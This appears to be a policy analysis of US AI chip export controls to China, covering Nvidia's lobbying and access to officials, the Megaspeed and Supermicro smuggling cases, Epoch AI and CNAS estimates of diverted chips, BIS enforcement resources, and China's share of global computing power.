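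Companies do not have to report which side they took on a bill or how much they spent lobbying on it. In early 2026 Nvidia's lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the National Security Council about export controls, including the House bill on remote access. Its spending total for that quarter also covers lobbying on energy, quantum computing and competition policy. Nvidia named five in-house lobbyists, four of whom had worked in government. It did not list Teter or Jensen Huang, its chief executive, so the filings largely omit the two people whose contacts with officials attracted the most attention.

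Donations are harder to trace. Nvidia's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) requires the company to report its political contributions twice a year. But ICCR, a coalition of investors, complained in a published shareholder resolution that Nvidia does not disclose how much of the money it gives trade associations and social welfare groups goes to lobbying.

### Whom Nvidia could reach

Huang met Trump on 10 July 2025, days before the administration agreed to license the H20. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) reports that the two met again on 3 December and discussed export controls, and that Huang then saw Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Huang told reporters that China would not accept degraded chips and that Nvidia should offer it "the most competitive chips we can". Trump approved the H200 five days later.

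Senator John Kennedy, a Republican on the committee, skipped the meeting because he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on sales to China. But Huang had other ways to reach the president, including a seat on his council of science and technology advisers, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. Three sources told CBS that Teter spoke to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day.

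The most direct evidence of influence comes from NVIDIA general counsel Tim Teter's closed-door interview with congressional investigators on 2 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority summarised it in *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent him draft security conditions for H200 sales in about early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. He combined their views into one position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with several government agencies.

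Regulators often ask companies whether a rule is workable, but this consultation was unusual because it privately gave the buyers a chance to edit conditions meant to restrain them. It does not show that lobbying caused the H200 decision, which Trump had already announced in December. The committee did not say which edits, if any, the government accepted.

Nvidia also approached officials who were investigating one of its customers, the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. Teter said that Kessler had directed him to the enforcement officials, who told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. But a Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorised the contact beforehand, and had told the investigators to handle the case "strictly by the book" (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*).

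BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not add it to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Teter testified that he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged the listing. His contacts show that Nvidia could reach the investigators, but not that Nvidia caused the delay.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have required Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or any other country under a US arms embargo. In late 2025 its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass.

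Microsoft and Amazon supported the act, which would have put them ahead of Chinese rivals in the queue for chips, according to TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. AI safety advocates and legislators who favour a hard line on China also supported it. Nvidia argued that the act would restrict global competition, and that it was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips. The White House sided with Nvidia and lobbied against the act.

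Lawmakers left the chip export measure out of the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported this at about midday Washington time on 3 December, the day of Huang's visit, so his meetings that day probably came too late to decide the outcome.

Amazon spent $17.89 million on lobbying in 2025 and Microsoft spent $9.36 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Their combined spending was more than five times Nvidia's. Both companies lobby on many subjects and may not have pushed hard for this act, particularly as they depend on Nvidia for chips. Even so, the result is hard to explain by money alone, and Nvidia's greater advantage was that the White House agreed with it.

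Nvidia's victory was also only partial. Six weeks later, BIS made it a condition of H200 licences that sales to China must not delay American orders. The condition has the same aim as the measure Nvidia had opposed, but it is weaker because BIS can drop it without asking Congress.

### Lobbying for stricter controls

Wealthy companies lobbied on both sides of the chip export debate. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in an interview for POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but he was talking about AI in general.

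Anthropic had defended the AI Diffusion Rule and wanted it made stricter. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more than $1 million on lobbying in a single quarter for the first time. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, more than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Both companies' totals include lobbying on other issues, so they overstate how much Anthropic spent supporting export controls and how much Nvidia spent opposing them.

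Think tanks such as IFP and CNAS also argued for controls, but they had less to offer politicians than companies did, because companies could promise investment and jobs. The think tanks' best allies were legislators and officials who already favoured the controls. In November 2026 these included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said of the chip restrictions "we just need them enforced", according to *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

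### What chip companies wanted and what they got

The table's third column is based on public statements and licence applications where they exist, and otherwise on what the companies were selling at the time.

| Date | Decision | What chip companies wanted | Result for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | BIS extends the controls to the A800 and H800 | To keep selling both chips | Lost |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | No such rule | Lost |
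| April 2025 | The government requires licences for the H20 | To keep selling it freely | Lost |
| May 2025 | BIS halts the AI Diffusion Rule | An end to the rule | Won |
| July 2025 | The government promises H20 licences | To resume sales | Won |
| August 2025 | The government asks for 15 per cent of revenue | Licences without a charge | Partly won |
| November 2025 | Trump declines to release Blackwell chips | To sell China competitive chips | Lost |
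| 3 December 2025 | News emerges that the defence bill omits the GAIN AI Act | Defeat of the act | Won |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump approves the H200 for a 25 per cent fee | To sell China competitive chips | Won, at a price |
| By May 2026 | BIS approves 879,868 chips for China | Licences for 3,444,160 | Partly won |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Few limits on sales abroad | Mixed |

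The companies won all their clear victories between May and December 2025, although they wanted much the same things before and after that period. The change of administration explains part of this pattern, but not the companies' losses in April and November 2025.

The table leaves out restrictions that officials dropped or delayed, such as the licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand drafted in July 2025. If companies helped to delay those, the table understates the industry's influence.

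### What timing can prove

The order of events can rule out some causes. Nvidia's spending in October 2025, for example, cannot have caused the H20 decision in July. But when a decision follows both lobbying and trade talks, the dates alone cannot show which mattered more.

Companies also lobby harder when they are in trouble. *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (Zafar, 2025) linked Nvidia's rising lobbying spending to the restriction on the H20. The restriction may have caused the increase in lobbying, and the government might have reversed the restriction anyway when the trade war eased.

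A meeting shortly before a decision can be a coincidence. If an executive meets the president n times a year at regular intervals, the share of days that fall within w days after a meeting is

n × w / 365

If meetings were held monthly, about 23 per cent of decisions (12 × 7 / 365) would come within a week after one, even if the meetings had no effect. If Teter really spoke to senior officials several times a day, every decision came soon after a conversation with Nvidia, including those that went against the company.

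The same reasoning would credit Anthropic's lobbying for the government's tightening of the rules in autumn 2026, because Anthropic outspent Nvidia that spring. Few people would accept that conclusion, since the Megaspeed scandal and pressure from the Treasury are more obvious causes.

### Lobbying or a president who wanted deals

The main alternative to the lobbying explanation is that Trump already wanted trade deals and would have used chip controls to get them whatever Nvidia did. The best evidence for judging between the two explanations comes from decisions where Nvidia's interests and the trade talks favored different outcomes.

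Trade bargaining can explain the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and the July decision on the H20 without any lobbying by Nvidia, though Huang's meeting with Trump that month may have affected the timing of the H20 decision.

Lobbying better explains the H200 decision, since Nvidia wanted the sales and, according to Rush Doshi, Beijing had not asked for them. However, the White House was considering H200 sales before Huang's visit in December, and David Sacks already favoured selling China more American chips. Huang may have strengthened the position of officials who agreed with him, without changing anyone's mind.

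The defeat of the GAIN AI Act fits either explanation, because it helped Nvidia and also left Trump free to offer chips in later negotiations.

Lobbying probably most affected which chips the government approved for export and on what terms. There is much less evidence that it made the administration willing to allow sales. The same spending might have achieved little under a president determined to keep the controls.

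### Huang's resignation and return

*Diva Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after the New York Times reported that he had had an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Mollman identifies her as Megaspeed's former chief executive. Her ties to Chinese intelligence are only alleged, and Beijing has rejected the accusations of spying, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*.

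Huang was back within two weeks. On 22 November Trump said he hoped Nvidia would reinstate him, and the board did so unanimously the next day (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Days earlier, the company's chair had said the board did "not intend" to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The board said information from the US government had left it confident that Huang posed no risk to national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

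Huang evidently kept Trump's support through the scandal, but BIS still released the rule on remote access four days after Huang resigned and imposed restrictions on Megaspeed the day he returned. The episode also gave Trump more influence over Nvidia, because Huang now owed his return as chief executive partly to him.

### Records that would help

Successive drafts of the H200 conditions would show whether officials adopted the Chinese companies' edits. Correspondence about the defence bill would show who asked for the GAIN AI Act to be removed from it, and whether the White House opposed the Act before or after hearing from Nvidia.

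The most useful records on the H20 and H200 decisions would be dated Commerce Department and White House memos, read alongside logs of calls and meetings with Huang and Teter. If officials had recommended the sales before Nvidia contacted them, lobbying cannot have given them the idea. If they changed their advice after a call and repeated Nvidia's arguments, the case that the company influenced them would be much stronger.

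On 19 November 2026 two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, asked Lutnick whether he had discussed Megaspeed with Nvidia, and whether anyone had given the company non-public information about the investigation. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Democrats take control of both houses in January and will then be able to subpoena the records.

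## How many banned chips reached China and why enforcement did not stop them

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate depends partly on guesswork. Smuggling on this scale might mean that no agency can keep small, valuable chips out of a country that wants them, or that Washington never gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the money, rules and political backing to stop the trade. The criminal cases and the bureau's finances help to distinguish between these explanations.

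### How chips leave lawful channels

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that use them. Others go first to server builders such as Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo, or to a few large distributors, which supply a looser network of small resellers around the world. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider it unfeasible to follow every chip through that network.

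A chip may change hands lawfully several times before someone diverts it. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) models two main routes. In one, shell companies in third countries buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, a working cloud company buys large numbers directly from a server builder or chip designer and sends on some of them. An inspector may expose a shell company just by visiting, since it has no use for thousands of servers. But a working cloud company has data centres and may have paying customers, so the inspector has to establish that some of its chips are missing.

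Traders in China can sell the chips openly because, according to Epoch AI, Chinese law does not forbid it. CNAS researchers found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

### Counting the chips at both ends

Every smuggled chip has to leave lawful channels and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI made two estimates of the total, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on chips for sale there.

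For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. They covered about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed:

total smuggled = A × a / d

Here A is the alleged quantity, a is the share of it that reached China, and d is the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for the unknowns from plausible ranges. The median total was 530,000 H100e. With a median detection rate of about 25 per cent, that total implies that roughly 130,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100e reached China.

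The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on research into tax evasion, where about 25 per cent of cases come to light, and corporate fraud, where 33 per cent do. It reasonably expected chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments.

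The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, while buyers arrange the rest themselves. A rough calculation with 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, near the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, gives

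75 × 1,600 / 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

Epoch AI's own estimate for 2024, which combines both methods, is 169,000. For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range of possible sellers and allowed for much larger sellers during the months when the H20 was banned. The Financial Times had reported that a single dealer sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

The sales method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the first because some of its quantities come from indictments. The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the higher estimate because both simulations occasionally produce very large totals, which raise the averages.

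The two methods agree fairly well. Overlapping evidence does not fully explain the agreement, since the five cases that appear in both sets involve only about 9,000 H100e in total. However, the ranges are so wide that any true total from 230,000 to 1.6 million would be consistent with both.

### How the detection rate changes the answer

Epoch AI's main text gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent. The table shows what different rates imply for the first method alone. The middle column uses the figure of about 130,000 H100e implied by Epoch AI's median results, and the last column shows the results if every allegation is true and every chip arrived.

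| Detection rate | Total with Epoch AI's discounts | Total if every allegation is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | about 1,330,000 H100e | about 2,820,000 H100e |
| 25 per cent | 530,000 | 1,130,000 |
| 50 per cent | 265,000 | 564,000 |
| 60 per cent | 221,000 | 470,000 |
| 80 per cent | 166,000 | 353,000 |

The total in the top row is eight times the total in the bottom row. Evidence from Chinese sellers makes the lowest totals less likely, so Epoch AI's combined range starts at 290,000 rather than 166,000.

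The total also depends heavily on two cases. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 of the alleged H100e and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed for about 111,000, together almost 90 per cent. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. In that case, the last column's total at a detection rate of 25 per cent would fall from 1,130,000 to about 680,000.

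### Why CNAS gave a lower figure

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. This estimate covers one year and counts chips rather than computing power, so it is not directly comparable to the figure of 660,000 H100e. Epoch AI presented its results alongside those of CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, which extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

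| Period | Source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Both years | Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The chip counts for 2024 are fairly close, but Epoch AI estimated more computing power because it assumed that more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s. For 2025, it assumed that about half were the newer Blackwells. By its figures, the number of smuggled chips grew by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their computing power tripled.

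The US government contributed to that growth when it restricted the H20 in April 2025, because Chinese buyers lost a legal supply and had more reason to pay smugglers. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of banned chips entered China between April and July, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100 equivalents. Black-market demand seemed to fall when the administration promised H20 licences in July, though Epoch AI could not tell whether it recovered after Beijing discouraged H20 purchases.

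A government can therefore reduce smuggling by allowing legal sales, but this gives up part of what the control was meant to achieve. By May 2026, BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips for China. Together they have about a third more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling, although Beijing kept most of them out.

### The main cases

| Case | Quantity alleged | Position in early December 2026 |
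|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers, about 141,000 H100e | One defendant has pleaded guilty, and the company's co-founder denies the charges |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 missing chips, or 111,000 H100e | Under criminal investigation, with no charges announced |
| Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life, Singapore | $390 million of servers, about 15,600 H100e | Singapore has charged five people and six companies |

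The quantities are allegations or estimates. Some of the most reliable numbers in Epoch AI's database come from much smaller cases, such as a plea deal involving the company Hao Global and 1,776 H100s.

**Supermicro.** In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, a large American server builder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the defendants allegedly hid their Chinese customers behind a company in South-East Asia, starting in about 2024. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that $510 million of servers reached China. Because other passages describe brokers diverting most of what the South-East Asian company ordered, Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers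 went to China. If only the $510 million arrived, the case would account for about 29,000 H100e rather than 141,000.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants allegedly got through an inspection by showing inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China, while one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. More inspections would therefore not be enough unless inspectors also checked that the machines worked.

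Super Micro contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw's trial may not begin until March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

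Epoch AI bases its figure for Megaspeed on the difference between two numbers in press reports. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's data centres listed only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 or so might have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or in transit when Nvidia made its count.

The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) published a joint timeline of the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. 黃 (2026) noted in *Megaspeed案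 美轉刑事調查*, a Taiwanese news report, that the timeline did not give the number or value of the chips involved.

Legislators from both parties want to know why the case took so long. On 12 November, the senior Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Committee on Finance (2026) cited reports that Commerce had suspended its investigation after Nvidia contacted the department. Six days later, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, requested briefings from Nvidia and the department (*Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*). On 2 December, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, asked the department's inspector general to look into conflicts of interest involving Nvidia (*Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump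 Administration Conflicts*, 2026).

The claim that Nvidia caused the suspension depends on when the Justice Department took over the case. Nvidia contacted the investigators in August 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). The official timeline places the takeover after the June inspection but gives no date. If the takeover came before August, Nvidia's contact cannot have caused it. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a compilation of news reports, places the takeover later in 2025 and attributes the suspension to a request from the Justice Department. That account relies on unnamed sources.

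**The Singapore prosecution.** Singapore's case concerns fraud, because its government does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). Prosecutors say executives of the Aperia Group told Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that one of the group's companies would be the final user of the servers the group bought. The head of a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Supermicro that the company would keep its servers and lease them to customers. Early investigations found that servers had gone on to Malaysia and most likely contained items subject to American controls (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026).

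Singapore charged the first three men in February 2025, a fourth executive in April 2026, and four companies that July. Aperia's chief executive pleaded not guilty (Hess, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*, 2026). On 13 November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth man and two more companies with money laundering (Singapore Police Force, *Fifth Individual And Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case*, 2026). Those companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). At eight chips each, the servers would have held about 7,300 chips, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 10,000 for Aperia as a whole.

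The investigation began with an anonymous tip, not a request from Washington or any other government. Singapore was also investigating Megaspeed and Alice Huang over possible false declarations about servers, though not for espionage. It asked the United States for help in September 2025 but said it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. The two governments discussed the case in Washington on 12 and 13 November (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). By 24 November they were working on a way for Singapore to help enforce the American controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

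### Who is liable after a resale

American law holds the original seller responsible for a later diversion only if the seller had "knowledge" that the buyer intended to divert the chips. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a seller can have "knowledge" without being certain. An exporter that sees warning signs in a transaction must ask questions, and avoiding the answers does not protect it. But if a distributor buys chips in an ordinary sale and one of its resellers later sends them to China, Nvidia and the server builder are normally not liable.

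A foreign reseller that violates US export rules is liable even if it has never done business in the United States, because the rules still apply to a chip when it is resold. BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, but for a criminal case the Justice Department has to obtain an indictment and get the suspect extradited. A small foreign reseller may have few assets that the US government can reach, and a shell company can close before anyone collects a fine.

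The companies that American officials can punish most easily are therefore often not liable, and those that are liable may be out of reach. Making chip designers and server builders liable for what happens after a resale would give them a stronger reason to investigate their customers, but it would also make them answerable for sales they did not make and might have had no way of discovering. Singapore's fraud charges suggest another approach. If a supplier asks every buyer where the servers will go, a buyer who lies and later diverts them may be committing a crime in its own country.

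### What BIS has to work with

In June 2025 BIS had an annual budget of $191 million, and the White House had requested $313 million for 2026. Only part of this pays for enforcement, which CNAS put at about $55 million a year. CNAS also estimated that smugglers had made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The enforcement budget had fallen over time in real terms, even though BIS had taken on the AI chip controls and a wide range of restrictions on Russia in 2022.

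The administration requested $450 million for 2027, more than twice the 2025 budget. Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close the gap. They say the agency has outdated technology and too few resources for the volume of goods it controls, and they favour methods that need few additional government staff.

Some of BIS's difficulties come from its rules rather than its budget. To find a missing chip, an inspector needs a list of the chips that should be present. BIS has records of what exporters shipped and to whom, but not of what is in a data centre today. It requires inventories from data centres in a special approval programme, but its general record-keeping rules do not require them from other owners. BIS could extend the requirement to every large buyer at little cost to itself, though the buyers would have more paperwork.

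BIS also needs the host government's permission to inspect data centres abroad. Its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers, but a less cooperative government could have kept them out. The licences that BIS has required since November 2026 for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries let it see more sales before they happen, but they also give it more applications to review, so part of any new money may go to licensing instead of catching smugglers.

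The joint statement on Megaspeed presented a much better enforcement record, citing 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and an eighteen-fold increase in Commerce Department penalties compared with the Biden years. The prosecutions are evidence that enforcement continued, but the penalty figure covers all export control cases, and a few large settlements could account for much of it.

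### Whether enforcement failed for technical or political reasons

Avellar and Grunewald judge that even the requested increase would leave BIS short, which could mean either that the task is too difficult or that Washington is still spending too little. One way to judge is to ask how often the authorities would have to stop shipments before smuggling became unprofitable. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled servers sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a smuggler pays 1 unit for a shipment, sells it for m, and has a chance s of losing it and paying a penalty f. Smuggling makes money on average only if

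s < (m − 1) / (m + f)

| Resale price (m) | Break-even chance with no penalty | Break-even chance with a penalty of twice the purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the purchase price | 33 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 2 times the purchase price | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |

If smugglers actually paid the penalty, BIS and its partners might need to stop only one shipment in seven to deter them, or one in four at the higher price. The risk of prison and smugglers' other costs would lower these figures, while the ease of abandoning a shell company would raise them. Better enforcement would also make smuggled chips scarcer and raise their price, which would offset some of the deterrent effect.

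Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 per cent includes chips discovered long after they had arrived, so it doesn't mean that the authorities stop that share of shipments. Epoch AI notes that BIS put Supermicro's shipments to the South-East Asian company on hold long before prosecutors announced charges.

The known trade is concentrated, which suggests that more money for enforcement would help. If two companies account for nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total, a few well-staffed investigations could cover most of it. Buyers of tens of thousands of chips need supplier records, financing and, if they claim to run the chips themselves, data centres large enough for inspectors to visit. The undetected trade might look different, though. Journalists found dozens of Chinese dealers who sold small lots, and a much larger BIS might still struggle to stop hundreds of such shipments.

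The cost is modest compared with the value of the trade. The duty on one quarter of Nvidia's licensed sales to China would be about $600 million, more than the annual budget requested for BIS. CNAS argued that extra enforcement could pay for itself, since several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. However, such penalties would be hard to collect from foreign shell companies.

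Lack of money is also a poor explanation for the slow response to Megaspeed. BIS inspected the company in June 2025 but did not add it to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about 17 months later. A listing requires evidence and agreement among officials, not more inspectors. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent placed responsibility with the Commerce Department, saying "Commerce has the pen", according to Public Trust Tracker. The Justice Department may have wanted to avoid disturbing a criminal investigation, but secrecy alone cannot explain the delay, because BIS agents had already interviewed the chief executive.

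BIS was not a well-funded, determined agency in 2024 and 2025, so the smuggling estimates do not show whether chip controls can be enforced or whether enough money would have stopped the trade. The weak enforcement is best described as neglect that began before Trump returned to office. His administration kept prosecuting smugglers and asked for a much larger BIS budget, but was slow to act against a major Nvidia customer.

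Serial numbers could replace guesswork about what share of smuggled chips investigators detect. If investigators recorded the numbers of 1,000 smuggled chips on sale in China and found that 250 came from cases they already knew about, the detection rate would be about 25 per cent, provided the sample was typical of the market. Random checks outside China could estimate the share of chips that have gone missing. If 5 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen chips were missing, the true share would probably lie between about 3.7 and 6.4 per cent.

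A larger BIS budget, if Congress approves it, would also help test why enforcement failed. Lack of money would look like an important cause if inspections and seizures increased and smuggled chips became rarer and more expensive in China. If the trade continued at the same volume, the technical explanation would gain support. Total spending would be a poor measure of enforcement because BIS could spend the money on licensing. Better measures would be the number of officers abroad, the checks each one completes and the time between a suspicion and a halt to shipments.

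## How much computing power the controls still denied China

At the end of 2025, weeks after President Trump approved H200 sales to China, Chinese companies could use perhaps 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power, about a seventh of the world's total. More than half came from smuggled chips or chips the companies rented abroad. Chinese chip designers supplied about a third, and many of their chips contained foreign parts.

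### Where the computing power came from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each source separately.

| Source | Median estimate, H100e | 90 per cent range | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16 per cent |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16 per cent |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32 per cent |
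| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36 per cent |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

A colleague at the newsletter worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and independently reached nearly the same total. The ranges are wide, so some of this agreement may be luck. With Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100e, the total would be about 3 million.

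The legal imports include about 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese chips' computing power, followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, with the equivalent of about 70,000 H100s, and Cambricon, with about 44,000.

Rented capacity is the largest source and the hardest to count. The biggest item in ChinaTalk's estimate is Oracle and ByteDance's cluster in Johor, Malaysia. The estimate also includes an allowance for undiscovered rentals. The author asked all four major American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms, but none would say.

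ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that distance hardly matters for training, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about distance, because most of the data exchanged in a training run moves between chips inside the data centre.

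### How analysts make the estimates

Nvidia does not publish its sales of each chip, so Epoch AI divides the revenue from a chip by its estimated price. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the April 2025 restriction took full effect. At about $11,400 each, that gives

4,600,000,000 / 11,400 ≈ 404,000 chips

or about 60,000 H100e. A price anywhere from $10,000 to $13,000 is plausible, so the number of chips could be between 354,000 and 460,000.

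We can check this method against Jensen Huang's public statements. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. For Huawei, which discloses much less, Epoch AI relies on estimates by outside analysts.

Chinese officials publish their own totals. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official figure of 788 exaflops for June 2025, measured with 16-bit numbers. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, and 788 exaflops equals about 800,000 H100s. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. If that figure also refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China.

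Adding up known data centres would give a lower figure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of verified Chinese clusters as a minimum, because coverage is limited and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

### The size of the American lead

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, well above ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese companies. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the world had about 20 million H100e, the figure ChinaTalk uses, these five companies owned about 14 million, or five times what China could use and nearly eight times what it had at home. Some of the chips that Chinese companies rent belong to American companies, so the fivefold figure slightly understates the five companies' advantage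 in ownership and overstates their advantage in use.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese owners hold just over 5 per cent of computing power, but this figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips and most of the smaller Chinese chip designers. Its newer estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and Chinese production, is that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

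American companies can also build much larger clusters. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and found that Horinger had roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

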